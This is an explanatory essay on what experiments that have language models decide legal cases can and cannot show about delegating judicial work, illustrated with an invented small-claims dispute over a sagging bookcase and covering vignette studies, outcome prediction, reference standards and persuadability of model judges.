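# What adjudication experiments with language models can and cannot justify about delegating judgment

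## How language models are tested as judges and what it means to delegate judgment

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers written instructions with text. Researchers now give such models legal cases to decide and compare the answers with judges' decisions, examiners' marks or their own reading of the law. The results matter outside universities because courts and governments must decide how much of a judge's work a model may take over. Delegation means giving a model some or all of that work, from advising or drafting to deciding, with or without human review.

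An invented small-claims dispute makes the steps easier to follow. Ruth Pell paid a joiner, Tom Garside, £1,400 for an oak bookcase. Within two months, three of the shelves had bowed under her late husband's vinyl records, and she wants her money back. Garside says he built shelves for books and nobody mentioned records, which weigh much more. Pell says she told him on the telephone. Nobody recorded the call, but there are some photographs and a text message in which she asked for strong shelves without saying what would go on them.

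### What a judge does with a case

The judge first has to settle what happened. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024), a paper on forecasting the outcome of trials, divides a trial into finding the facts from both sides' evidence and arguments, and applying the law to those facts. In Pell's case the most important fact is the telephone call. The judge will listen to both accounts, compare them with the text message, and perhaps ask about something neither party addressed, such as why Garside chose that thickness of board.

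She also has to identify the law. Suppose the rule is that goods must be reasonably fit for any purpose the customer made known to the seller. Applying it takes judgment even when the facts are clear, because a shelf that sags by a centimetre but still holds its load may or may not be "reasonably fit". She then gives reasons for her decision, which matter most to whoever lost. If that person appeals, a higher court may set the decision aside.

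In practice these steps overlap. The telephone call matters only because the customer's stated purpose matters under the rule, so the judge needs some idea of the law before she knows which facts to look for. *Legal Fact Prediction* also points out that the facts usually aren't final until the judge reaches judgment. So anyone who gives a model a settled statement of facts has already done part of the judge's job.

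The judge works from the full record, which is everything before the court, including pleadings, evidence, testimony, briefs and procedural history. Pell's record is only a few pages and an hour of talk. It could still make a hard case, meaning one on which competent lawyers disagree because the law, the facts or both leave the answer open. The sum at stake has little to do with whether a case is hard.

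### What a language model does with a case

Judicial guidance for England and Wales of 31 October 2025 defines large language models as systems that learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a sentence (reproduced in full by the immigration-law network EIN in *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*). A model produces a ruling in the same way as any other output. A researcher supplies a text, called the prompt, and the model computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, adds one fragment, and repeats this until the answer is complete. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gave 20 models or model set-ups the facts of a case, the central legal issue and an argument for each side in random order, and told them to decide as a court in the relevant jurisdiction would. In this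 basic arrangement, the model cannot question witnesses or request missing documents.

The same prompt can produce different rulings. One reason is sampling: the software draws each fragment of text at random, in proportion to the fragments' probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how freely it draws. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable fragment, which should make the output repeatable but often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the main cause to server load. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is and which the user can't control,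 can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but if "Pell" and "Garside" are almost equally probable at the word that names the winner, a tiny difference can change which name is chosen, and the rest of the text follows from that name.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measure how stable a model's answers are by asking it the identical question 20 times and dividing the count of the most frequent answer by 20. Fourteen rulings for Pell and six for Garside would give a stability of 70%. With two possible winners, the figure cannot fall below 50%. Unwanted variation between decisions on the same case is called noise, and human judges produce it too. Two judges might hear Pell and Garside on the same afternoon and believe different people. A stable model can still be incorrect, since it may give the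 same wrong answer 20 times. The wording of the prompt is another source of variation, which repeating a single prompt cannot reveal.

### Four kinds of study

A vignette is a short case that researchers have written or condensed, and in which they can vary chosen details. In one version, Pell is a widow and the records belonged to her husband; in another, she is a dealer storing stock. Varying a second detail, such as whether an earlier ruling favours her, makes four versions. Each version is about a page long, with the facts already settled. The result is the share of rulings for the widow minus the share for the dealer, with everything else held constant. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used this two-by-two design with a simulated war crimes appeal. The design is good at isolating causes and doesn't need a correct answer to do so. It can show, for instance, whether a model leans towards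 formalism, which means deciding by the stated legal rule without giving weight to sympathy or to fairness outside the rule. The difference in percentages cannot settle whether a judge ought to lean that way.

In legal judgment prediction, researchers train or prompt models to state how a court decided or will decide a case. The inputs come from real disputes, usually from the published decision with the result removed, and they measure how often the model's answer matches the court's. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) gave models a brief description and a summary of the facts for each of 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal decisions. The models had to choose between win, loss and other. Law doctoral students made the same prediction from the same restricted material, which gives a fairer human comparison than a tribunal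 that saw everything. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which gives each outcome equal weight, so a model gains little by always guessing the most common one. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), by contrast, used only filings made before the outcome, counted settlement as a possible result and tested models on later cases than those they had learned from.

The difference in source material matters because of two hazards. Outcome leakage occurs when the test input contains information that existed only once the court had decided. For example, a summary reporting that Pell "failed to establish" what she said on the telephone reveals the outcome. Contamination occurs when the model's training data contains a test case, its outcome or commentary on it, so the model may be recalling the answer.

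In an examination study, a model takes an exam written for human candidates. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. The models took a knowledge test and a practical written part, and the researchers compared their marks with the official pass threshold. The researchers also had models grade the answers and compared those grades with the examining committee's. Computer scientists call such grading "LLM-as-a-judge", a confusing term in this field because the model is marking exam answers, not deciding cases. An examination tests legal knowledge and written argument under uniform conditions. Its weak point is construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, which Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) discuss in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial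 intelligence for legal applications*. A bar examination assumes that people who pass can also do other legal work. They argue that this assumption is already doubtful for people and is unfounded for language models, which may reach the answer by memory or shortcut.

In field trials, researchers randomly give some judges in working courts access to an assistant, often with training, and leave others without it so that the groups are comparable. The judges continue to hear their ordinary cases with the full record. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports such a trial in Pakistan with an assistant called JudgeGPT, measuring use of the tool, cases resolved, appeals and the quality of written judgments. Such measures describe courts that have the tool, so they don't directly show how the model would have ruled by itself. They are also indirect measures of justice. If Pell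 wrongly loses and doesn't appeal because it would cost more than a bookcase is worth, the appeal rate won't reflect the mistake.

Examinations and prediction studies compare the model's decision with a reference standard, such as the court's ruling or the researchers' own reading of the law. Ground truth is the correct answer itself, which in many legal cases is unknown or disputed. If the court's ruling is the reference standard and the judge wrongly disbelieved Pell, a model that also rules for Garside is marked correct. According to Kapoor and colleagues, how easily a legal task can be tested depends on whether it has a clear correct answer and whether the tester can observe the relevant information. On both counts, it is easy to test whether a model correctly sorts Pell's papers under "consumer contract" and hard to test whether it believes the right person about a telephone call.

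### Levels of delegation

At the lowest level, the model helps with research by listing statutes and earlier rulings on made-to-order goods, or by condensing the parties' papers into a page. It must return sources that exist, are in force and belong to the right jurisdiction, and it must omit nothing that would change the outcome. A judge can check the sources by opening them, but omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the list shows that a ruling is missing. The guidance that EIN reproduced accepts that these tools are potentially useful for summarising, provided someone takes care over accuracy, but advises against using them to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently. It also requires judges to read the underlying documents themselves.

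Drafting comes next, and its timing makes a large difference. In *The Order of Work*, Schlegel, a judge, proposes that the system first organise the record and write a neutral memorandum. The judge, who has also read the record, then sets a preliminary direction and explains her reasoning, and only after that do the drafting tools unlock. For this use, the draft must express the judge's actual reasons and add no fact or argument that she has not adopted. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a more ambitious arrangement, "simulated judgments", in which models contribute to the judicial opinion while the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. This arrangement depends as much on the judge as on the software, because she must be able to spot a plausible reason for Garside that the evidence does not support, and have the time to look for it.

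A model's standalone accuracy is how often its own answers match the reference standard when no human takes part. This can differ from the accuracy of a judge who receives the model's recommendation, such as "find for the claimant, £1,400", before making up her mind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) draw a similar distinction for tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They ask how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how its advice affects judges' decisions, and they stress that an answer to one question does not determine the others. A tool may outperform judges in a comparison and still change nothing if they ignore it. So a recommendation must be good enough to improve on the judge's unaided decision, and she must have some way of telling when to depart from it.

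The model may also decide the case, subject to human review. Pell receives a ruling and can ask a human judge to look again. This arrangement may be cautious, but it relies on the losing party to find the errors. The reasons must be clear enough for her to see what went wrong, asking for review must be easy and affordable enough to be worthwhile, and the judge must consider the case afresh. Mistakes that nobody contests will still stand, so the model must be accurate enough in those cases without review.

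If the system's decision is final, no human checks it later, so the system must do everything the judge does: establish what was said on the telephone, find and apply the rule, and give reasons that explain the result. Something must also replace appeal, or the community must accept errors that nobody will correct. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of 9 October 2026, says that AI in England and Wales will "support but not replace" judicial decision-making. On an ordinary reading, that rules out a model deciding Pell's claim, with or without review.

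### From a study result to a permission

Suppose that a model has ruled on 200 written summaries of consumer disputes and matched the court in 180. A ministry proposes to use it for claims like Pell's. Between the score and the proposal lies a chain of inference, and each link is a claim that could be false:

1. What the model did with a short summary, it can also do with the full record, where the telephone call is still in dispute.
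2. The reference standard is close enough to ground truth for a match to count as a correct decision.
3. The score does not depend on contamination or outcome leakage, neither of which can help with a claim that no court has decided.
4. Skill at the tested task, such as forecasting a court's ruling or answering an examination question, carries over to deciding what the law requires.
5. A good average over 200 cases means a dependable answer in this one, whichever run of the model happens to produce it.
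6. The version the court will use behaves like the version the researchers tested.
7. If a judge keeps the decision, the model's standalone accuracy turns into better decisions by the judge.
8. Results on routine disputes extend to the hard cases that will arrive among them.
9. A system that performs this well, and makes these errors, may properly hold this part of a judge's authority.

More data could strengthen or break the first eight links, but the ninth also requires a view about who may exercise public power over Pell and what that person or system owes her in return. Which links are needed depends on how much is delegated. Using a model as a research aid can still be justified if the second link fails, because nobody is asking it who should win. Letting a model make the final decision does not require the seventh link, because there is no judge left to advise.

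*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts testing specialists' argument-based view of validity, which treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted or used. On that view, it makes little sense to call the 200-case test valid without specifying the claim it is meant to support. The test may be valid for the claim that the model matches courts on summaries of this type but invalid for the claim that it can decide Pell's case. Each further inference requires meeting further conditions.

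Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that inferences that are sound individually may not be sound when combined. Suppose one study shows that a model rules accurately on summaries of consumer disputes, and another shows that judges with a drafting assistant finish more cases. Both may be well conducted, but if the assistant runs on a different model and the judges never asked it who should win, the second finding does not build on the first. Reynolds proposes auditing how the steps connect by recording what each inference projects and on what evidence. For Pell's claim, that means checking that the model, the task and the type of case stay the same from one step to the next.

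## Short case summaries compared with full case records

The first step in the argument is to infer from how a model decides a short written case how it would decide with everything before a court. *Judge AI* is useful for testing this inference because Posner and Saran repeated an earlier experiment on human judges and could compare the model's rulings with theirs.

### The war crimes appeal

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports the earlier experiment. Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges (31 in later papers) 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a real case, with minor changes, from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The briefs were fictitious and addressed a single, easily understood legal issue. According to an early abstract by Spamann and Klöhn, *Experimental Investigation of Legal Reasoning and Judicial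 Decision-making*, the judges did not know the tribunal's legal system, so they could not simply decide as they usually would at home.

The researchers varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether a precedent, meaning an earlier ruling on the same issue, supported the decision under appeal or went against it. Each judge read only one of the four versions. The share of judges who upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent, admittedly a weak one, had no detectable effect. Law professors whom the researchers surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with 91 students from elite US law schools and found that the students responded to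 the precedent and hardly at all to the defendant.

Posner and Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), by a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, the packet contained a set of facts, the briefs, a summary of the lower court's opinion and a summary of the statute. GPT-4o ruled much as the students had. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. Mousicos (2025) reports in *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy*, a press report, that the students followed precedent in 85% of their decisions and the model in over 90%. According to commentary on the paper, the model also upheld the conviction in each of 25 runs with a sympathetic defendant.

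Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o less formalistic by changing their prompts. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. Mousicos reports that they also introduced it to legal realism, the theory that judges decide partly on grounds outside the law, and urged it to think about justice more broadly. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that another language model drafted and the two researchers edited, they report that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. In the January 2025 version of their abstract, they reported "little success" with these prompts, and in the October revision they reported none. Other researchers have found that similar prompts do reduce models' formalism somewhat, so the failure may be specific to GPT-4o or to this case.

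### What a controlled vignette can establish

Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges in the original experiment discussed the precedent and policy in their written reasons but never mentioned the defendant's character. Someone who read only those reasons would have concluded that character played no part. Studying real judgments would not have settled the question either, because sympathetic defendants in real cases may also face weaker evidence or have better lawyers. The experiment assigned judges at random to two groups whose cases differed only in the defendant's character. The gap between the groups therefore estimates the effect of the defendant's character on the decision, whatever reasons the judges gave.

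With 32 judges, about 16 read about each defendant, so the 45-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of very roughly 30 points either way. The effect of sympathy could be modest or very large. The precedent could also easily have had a 20-point effect that went undetected, so the lack of a detectable effect doesn't show that it had none.

Researchers can run a model on all four versions as often as they like, and a fresh session carries nothing over from the last one. But 25 runs of GPT-4o on one packet are not equivalent to 25 judges, who would bring different habits and experience, or to 25 cases. Further runs would show more precisely how GPT-4o answers this appeal, but almost nothing about how it would answer another.

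An experiment showing that a model ignored sympathy in one packet doesn't establish that it will ignore sympathy in court, where the cases and kinds of sympathy will differ and the input will be much messier. Even among human judges, the sympathy effect has not generalized well. When Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case, they found no evidence of it. Sympathy also takes more forms than the war crimes packet offered. Liu (2026), for instance, tests models with sentencing vignettes that vary the victim's virtue and the prestige of a person's job, employer and credentials.

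More important, the war crimes packet kept sympathy and law apart. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal issue, so a reader could ignore it without missing anything relevant. Sympathy and law are harder to separate in Ruth Pell's claim over the bowed bookcase. Even if a model gives her widowhood no weight as a reason to award her £1,400, it must still decide whether she told Tom Garside on the telephone about the records. Her account of her late husband's collection may make that conversation sound more likely. Sympathy would then affect the finding of fact, even if the model went on to apply the rule about fitness for purpose strictly. The war crimes packet could not detect this, because nobody had to decide whom to believe.

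### What drops out when a case becomes a summary

Anyone condensing Pell's claim into a page has to decide how to report the telephone call. The writer can state that she mentioned the records, in which case she probably wins if the shelves were unfit for them, or that she didn't, in which case she probably loses. Either statement removes the contested evidence. A careful writer would report both accounts, but the model would still receive two sentences of equal length in the same neutral prose, without the hesitation, the over-rehearsed detail or the answer that changed when somebody asked again. Such signs are much of what a judge uses to assess credibility. Judges may well be overconfident about reading them, but a summary deprives the model of any chance to use the reliable ones. Paar (2026), who argues that AI cannot fill the role of a judge, lists social skills for fact-finding among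 the core capabilities the job requires.

Summaries also remove the task of judging relevance, though this is harder to notice. Every fact in a vignette is there because somebody thought it might matter, or because the experimenter wanted to vary it. Pell's actual papers might include a delivery note, four emails about the colour of the oak and an invoice that gives the thickness of the boards. To use the invoice, a judge has to realise that thickness bears on what load the joiner expected. A model given a summary doesn't have to pick out the thickness from the other details, because the summary's writer has already chosen whether to include it. If the writer left it out, the model can't consider it.

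Summaries can also hide the fact that a document is missing. If Garside refers to a written quotation that nobody has produced, a judge can ask for it, or may in some circumstances hold its absence against him. A reader of the summary can't tell that it is missing. Summaries also leave out much of the procedure, such as who has to prove what, whether to admit a late photograph, and whether to adjourn so that Pell can find her telephone records. Judges have to decide these questions too, and some of those decisions settle the case. Procedure also gives a judge ways to act on a dispute before ruling on it. Norton, the judge in the exchange with Rapoport, says she often warns lawyers that they may not like the result and suggests that they settle.

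She also says that live argument can change her mind. After reading the briefs, doing her own research and talking to her clerks, she sometimes expects to rule one way, but "after hearing the evidence and arguments I've ruled the other way". Even before the hearing, she knows much more about the case than any vignette contains. One judge's recollection is weak evidence of how often hearings change results, but it identifies a step that the experiment cannot reproduce, because the fictitious briefs were fixed and nobody could question counsel.

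Nobody in the experiment, human or model, is responsible for a real ruling. The judges in the workshop knew that no defendant would go to prison or walk free because of what they wrote. It is hard to say how this affected their decisions. A judge with a real defendant in front of her might be more cautious about departing from precedent, or more reluctant to uphold a doubtful conviction. For a model, a more realistic experiment would not remove the difficulty, because in court somebody has to answer for the ruling. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a 2026 lecture in which Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

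A full record can also be easier for a model to judge than a summary. For example, a second text message that the summariser cut for length might show that Garside knew about the records all along. A model's score on summaries may therefore understate or overstate how well it would do with the full record, and the score alone cannot show which.

### Facts that a court has already found

Fact-finding is the most important thing a summary removes, because the facts a model receives are usually ones a court has already found. *Legal Fact Prediction*, a 2024 paper on trials, measured part of the effect of withholding those facts. The researchers started with 1,000 Chinese civil judgments, 100 for each of ten types of dispute, and kept the 657 that described the evidence clearly enough. Models had to say whether the court had fully supported, partly supported or rejected each of the claimant's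 demands.

One of the cases concerned a restaurant's lease. The landlord claimed about 142,000 yuan and said the tenant was still there on 7 July 2023. The tenant cited a closure application and a chat record as evidence that it had left on 31 May. The court found that the tenant had not moved out before 7 July and owed rent for June, and awarded about 36,000 yuan. A model given a summary that says "the tenant remained until July" has little left to decide about the June rent.

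*Legal Fact Prediction* compared three kinds of input. In the first, the model received the demands and a list of the parties' evidence. In the second, it predicted the facts from that list and then used its prediction. In the third, it received the facts found by the court.

| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and predicted facts | Facts found by the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
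| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |

Always answering "fully supported" would have been right for 38.7% of the demands, and these 2024 models did only modestly better. Each scored five to six points lower without the court's findings. But the models in the evidence-only condition did not receive raw evidence. They received lists that the researchers had extracted from the judgments, mostly with GPT-4o, and an entry typically named a document and stated what the party said it proved. The median claimant had four items. The judge had already chosen which items to mention, and because a judgment is written after the event, the list can also reveal the outcome. Starting from an unsorted case file could therefore lower scores by considerably more than five points.

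When GPT-4o worked from its own predicted facts, its accuracy varied with whether the defendant had filed evidence. In cases where claimants won everything, it judged 88% of the demands correctly if the defendant had filed no evidence, but only 31% if the defendant had. In cases where claimants lost everything, it judged 72% correctly if the defendant had filed evidence and 30% if not. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that treats the existence of a defence as a sign that the defence is good. The models are old, and newer ones may do much better, but a summary of settled facts cannot test whether a model makes this mistake.

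### How far the quality of argument moves a model

Researchers have tried to restore some of what short case summaries leave out, including advocacy. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, on the assumption that a dissent marks a hard case. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each, covering both sides of every case. Twenty judge models or set-ups then ruled on the cases in about 24,000 trials, with the two parties' arguments always coming from different advocate models.

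Each advocate appeared at random on either side of each case, so the merits should cancel out. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, every advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability for a pair of advocates as the distance from that half:

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of trials each advocate won, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, *p* is 50/200, or 0.25. A *p* of 0 means the wins were evenly split, and 0.5 means one advocate won every trial.

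Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, faced GPT-4o, the weakest, it won 63% to over 90% of the time. The researchers reran these trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. This changed the winner in 11% of trials for the most stable judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58% for the least stable, GPT-5-nano on its minimal reasoning setting.

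GPT-5-nano on that setting also shows that a low persuadability score does not always mean a model has independent judgment. Its score was among the lowest, but when the researchers showed it only an argument against its initial ruling, it changed sides in 82% of trials, compared with 17% to 19% for GPT-5.1. Apparently it resisted the better of two competing arguments because it could not tell which was better. Larger models more often seemed to hold a view of their own, though some were, oddly, easier to sway when the prompt also contained their own earlier answer. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 55% of trials in that condition, compared with 11% when it read the opposing argument alone.

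Judges should be open to persuasion, since a hearing would otherwise be pointless. The concern is whether the models responded to better law or to smoother prose, and the evidence on that is mixed. Suttle and Lillis had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself, and gave only one of the two a summary of the arguments from the real appeal. The one with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin, so legal content made some difference. But two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on the better one in only 100. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently did.

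These findings complicate the view of the model as a strict formalist. They don't contradict *Judge AI*, because GPT-4o was not among the judges here, but they show that a system's decisions can be unaffected by a defendant's misfortunes and still depend on how well somebody pleads. Suttle and Lillis told Scottish Legal News, in *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* (2026), that such systems could favour whichever party has better representation or better AI tools. That is a real worry if Garside pays for a stronger model to write his statement and Pell writes hers on her own.

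It is hard to tell from these numbers how serious this worry is. The experiment has no human comparison, and good advocates presumably sway human judges too, since clients pay so much for them. It is also a vignette study, in which a language model condensed the facts from the published opinions into three paragraphs and neither side could answer the other. With a full record, a judge might find the point that a weak advocate forgot, but a strong advocate would also have hundreds of pages from which to build a story.

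### Longer and less orderly files

Early attempts to go beyond summaries were limited by the size of the input. In 2023 the lawyer Ralph Losey gave GPT-4 the real briefs from an appeal and the lower court's decision. He had to submit the documents in parts because other methods failed (Losey 2023, *Circuits in Session*). The model produced detailed summaries before he asked it to predict the outcome, so summaries were still part of the procedure, but the model wrote them.

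Two years later, models could take in more text, but length was still a problem. Debevoise's *Which OpenAI Model for Legal Work?* (2025), a law firm's practical guidance, put the limit for the main GPT-5 model at about 190 pages. Beyond that, the system might reject the request or drop the earliest material. Very large inputs could reduce precision even when they fitted, so the firm suggested splitting documents into pieces of 30 to 50 pages and asking about each separately. This is advice from users, not a measured result, and the page limit is the part most likely to be out of date. Splitting can also hide contradictions in a contested case. If a builder's letter on page 12 contradicts his witness statement on page 170, the two end up in different pieces, and someone has to think of comparing them.

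Researchers could measure how length and disorder affect rulings by giving a model the same case in four forms: a two-page summary, the complete file in good order, the same file with the documents shuffled, and the file with an important document missing. A change in the ruling between the first two would show the combined effect of length and of whatever the summary left out, while a change between the second and third would show the effect of disorder alone. Neither Posner and Saran nor Suttle and Lillis made that comparison, and *Legal Fact Prediction* replaced the court's findings with short lists. These experiments therefore don't show how much to discount a model's score on summaries when estimating its performance on full files.

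### Human experiments, appeals and disputes on paper

A defender of *Judge AI* can fairly reply that the human judges also worked from a packet, with settled facts, fixed briefs, no witnesses and nothing at stake. Anyone who cites the original experiment as proof that sympathy sways judges, but dismisses the model's result because it comes from a vignette, is applying a double standard. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments, particularly those with real judges as subjects, plausibly carry over to real courts. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, Engel (2022) asks, among other questions, what experiments show about how contested evidence and procedural safeguards affect human decisions.

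The reply successfully defends the comparison. The judges and the model faced the same task on this packet and behaved differently. It gives much less support for delegation, because judges are not appointed on the basis of a 55-minute simulated appeal. Evidence about judges also includes their years of practice, decisions in full cases and reversals on appeal. A model with only a vignette result has no such record. If law students are poor stand-ins for judges in these experiments, as Spamann and Klöhn found, then we also need separate evidence of how a model behaves outside the packet.

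Some real judicial work resembles deciding a vignette. An appeal court often takes the facts as the trial court found them and decides a point of law on written briefs. GPT-4o received similar material in *Judge AI*, so the paper is more relevant to appeals than to trials, though an appeal judge may still have to check the record to see whether the evidence supported a finding. Documents-only disputes, including some arbitrations, are closer in another respect, because no decision-maker hears witnesses and a model's inability to watch them is therefore no disadvantage.

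Pell's claim could be decided on paper. She and Garside would each send in a signed statement with the photographs and the text message, and whoever decided the case would read perhaps a dozen pages. Length would be no obstacle, and there would be no live advocacy to miss. But the statements would disagree about whether Pell mentioned the records on the telephone, and nobody would have settled that before the papers arrived.

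## Scoring decisions when no one knows the correct answer

Suppose a model reads the dozen pages in Pell's claim and rules for Garside. A researcher can't check that ruling against a recording of the telephone call, because none exists. Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by choosing a case in which nobody disputes the facts and the law seems to point to one result. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran's second comparison of models with judges, used such a case. GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of cases, and 61 US federal judges did so in 52%.

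### A car accident and two ways of choosing the law

The judges' figure comes from the car accident experiment by Klerman and Spamann, who gave each judge realistic materials and 50 minutes. When an accident has links to several states, a court must first decide which state's law governs the claim, a question known as choice of law. Each judge acted as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The choice affected the damages, because in some versions the applicable law appeared to cap them.

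The researchers varied three details, which made eight versions. One was the state where the court sat. Wyoming has a rule, known as *lex loci delicti*, that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a standard, which asks which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and leaves the court to weigh the connections. Another detail was where the accident happened and where both parties lived, which were always different states. The last was which party seemed more sympathetic, which should have made no difference. The expected answers were these:

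| Place of accident | Home of both parties | Wyoming (rule) | South Dakota (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges at all, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. In a summary for a blog on the conflict of laws, they add that the judges leaned somewhat towards the plaintiff under both the rule and the standard, and that those who should have applied the standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident instead. In a January 2021 draft, they had reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain more than standards. The published article draws a weaker conclusion from the same 61 judges, which suggests that 61 decisions are too few to settle much.

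Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on the case, and it gave the expected answer under both the rule and the standard. Gemini 3 Pro did too, but some other models did not. The judges did better under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What counted as an error

To keep the two experiments comparable, Posner and Saran used the original definition of an error, which is any departure from the law. Here that means any answer other than the one in the table. They caution that a judge who departs from the apparent answer under a standard may be using the discretion that the standard gives her, so her decision may be lawful.

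The place of the accident is one of the connections a court weighs under the "most significant relationship" test. A judge in the South Dakota group who gave it the most weight could have defended her result in a written judgment, but the researchers scored it as wrong. Judges in the Wyoming group could hardly offer the same defence, because their rule specifies the one fact that matters.

The 52% is also hard to interpret because several ways of deciding would produce a similar score. There were only two possible answers, so judges tossing coins would score about 50%. Judges who always applied the law of the place of the accident would also score 50%, since they would be right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota version. So would judges who always chose the state without a cap, because that state's law was the expected answer in half the versions. Klerman and Spamann's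 findings suggest some mixture of habit and generosity to plaintiffs. The experiment doesn't show that federal judges understand about half the law they apply, though a headline reporting the 52% could give that impression.

The results by state would help to separate these explanations, but the available figures conflict. According to a database summary of Klerman and Spamann's article, judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and less than half the time under the standard. If the groups were roughly equal in size, an overall figure of 52% would require a rate below 30% under the standard. That would fit the judges' attachment to the place of the accident. But a gap of nearly 50 points between two groups of 30 would be statistically significant, and Posner and Saran report that the gap was not. The figures probably count different things. Even the overall 52% has a margin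 of error of about plus or minus 12 points.

GPT-5's score of 100% rests on only four legal questions. The experiment used eight versions of the case, but sympathy was legally irrelevant, which leaves the four questions in the table, and its two rows are mirror images. Repeated runs showed only how the model answers those four questions. It answered them without slips, which the judges could not do in 50 minutes. A federal judge would normally have a law clerk to prepare a memorandum on such a point, and would know that an appeal court might read the result. The experiment removed both safeguards from the judges but tested GPT-5 in its ordinary conditions.

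### Reference standards compared

*Silicon Formalism* scores decisions against the researchers' reading of the law. This is one of several reference standards, and a model's score can change a great deal depending on which one researchers use.

| Reference standard | What agreement with it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' reading of the law | Whether the model reads the doctrine as the researchers do | Other defensible readings and lawful discretion |
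| The court's actual ruling | Whether the model reproduces what happened | The court's mistakes, and what another judge would have done |
| Majority of a panel | Whether the model sides with most of several judges | The strength of the dissent, and mistakes the judges share |
| Survival on appeal | Whether the model agrees with rulings that withstood a challenge | Mistakes nobody appealed, and findings of fact that appeal courts leave alone |
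| Expert grading | Whether specialists think well of the answer | Disagreement among specialists, and the pull of fluent prose |
| Ordinary people's judgments | Whether the model shares a common view of what is reasonable | Whether the law adopts that view |
| Consistency | Whether the model gives the same answer again | Whether the answer is right |

Most prediction studies use the court's actual ruling as the correct answer, because courts publish rulings in large numbers and nobody has to pay an expert to produce them. But if Pell would win before one judge and lose before another, the answer recorded for her case depends on which judge heard it, and a model cannot work that out from the merits. *The Judge Variable* (2025) starts from the question of what would happen if two judges received exactly the same case. It calls recruiting judges for such an experiment impractical, partly because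 they tend to take offence at the suggestion of inconsistency. Instead, it trains specialist models on the decisions of identified judges and compares them with a general model trained on similar cases from many judges. Klerman and Spamann's 61 volunteers show that recruitment is possible, though not on the scale of a prediction study.

Survival on appeal shows that a second court has reviewed a decision, but not necessarily that the decision was correct. Appeal courts often ask only whether the first judge was entitled to reach her conclusion, so a finding about who said what on the telephone will usually survive whether or not it is true. Nobody can appeal against a ruling that a model gave in an experiment, so researchers can check only whether the model agrees with human rulings that other courts later upheld. Those rulings are an unrepresentative sample, because they come only from cases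 in which the losing party could afford to appeal and then lost again.

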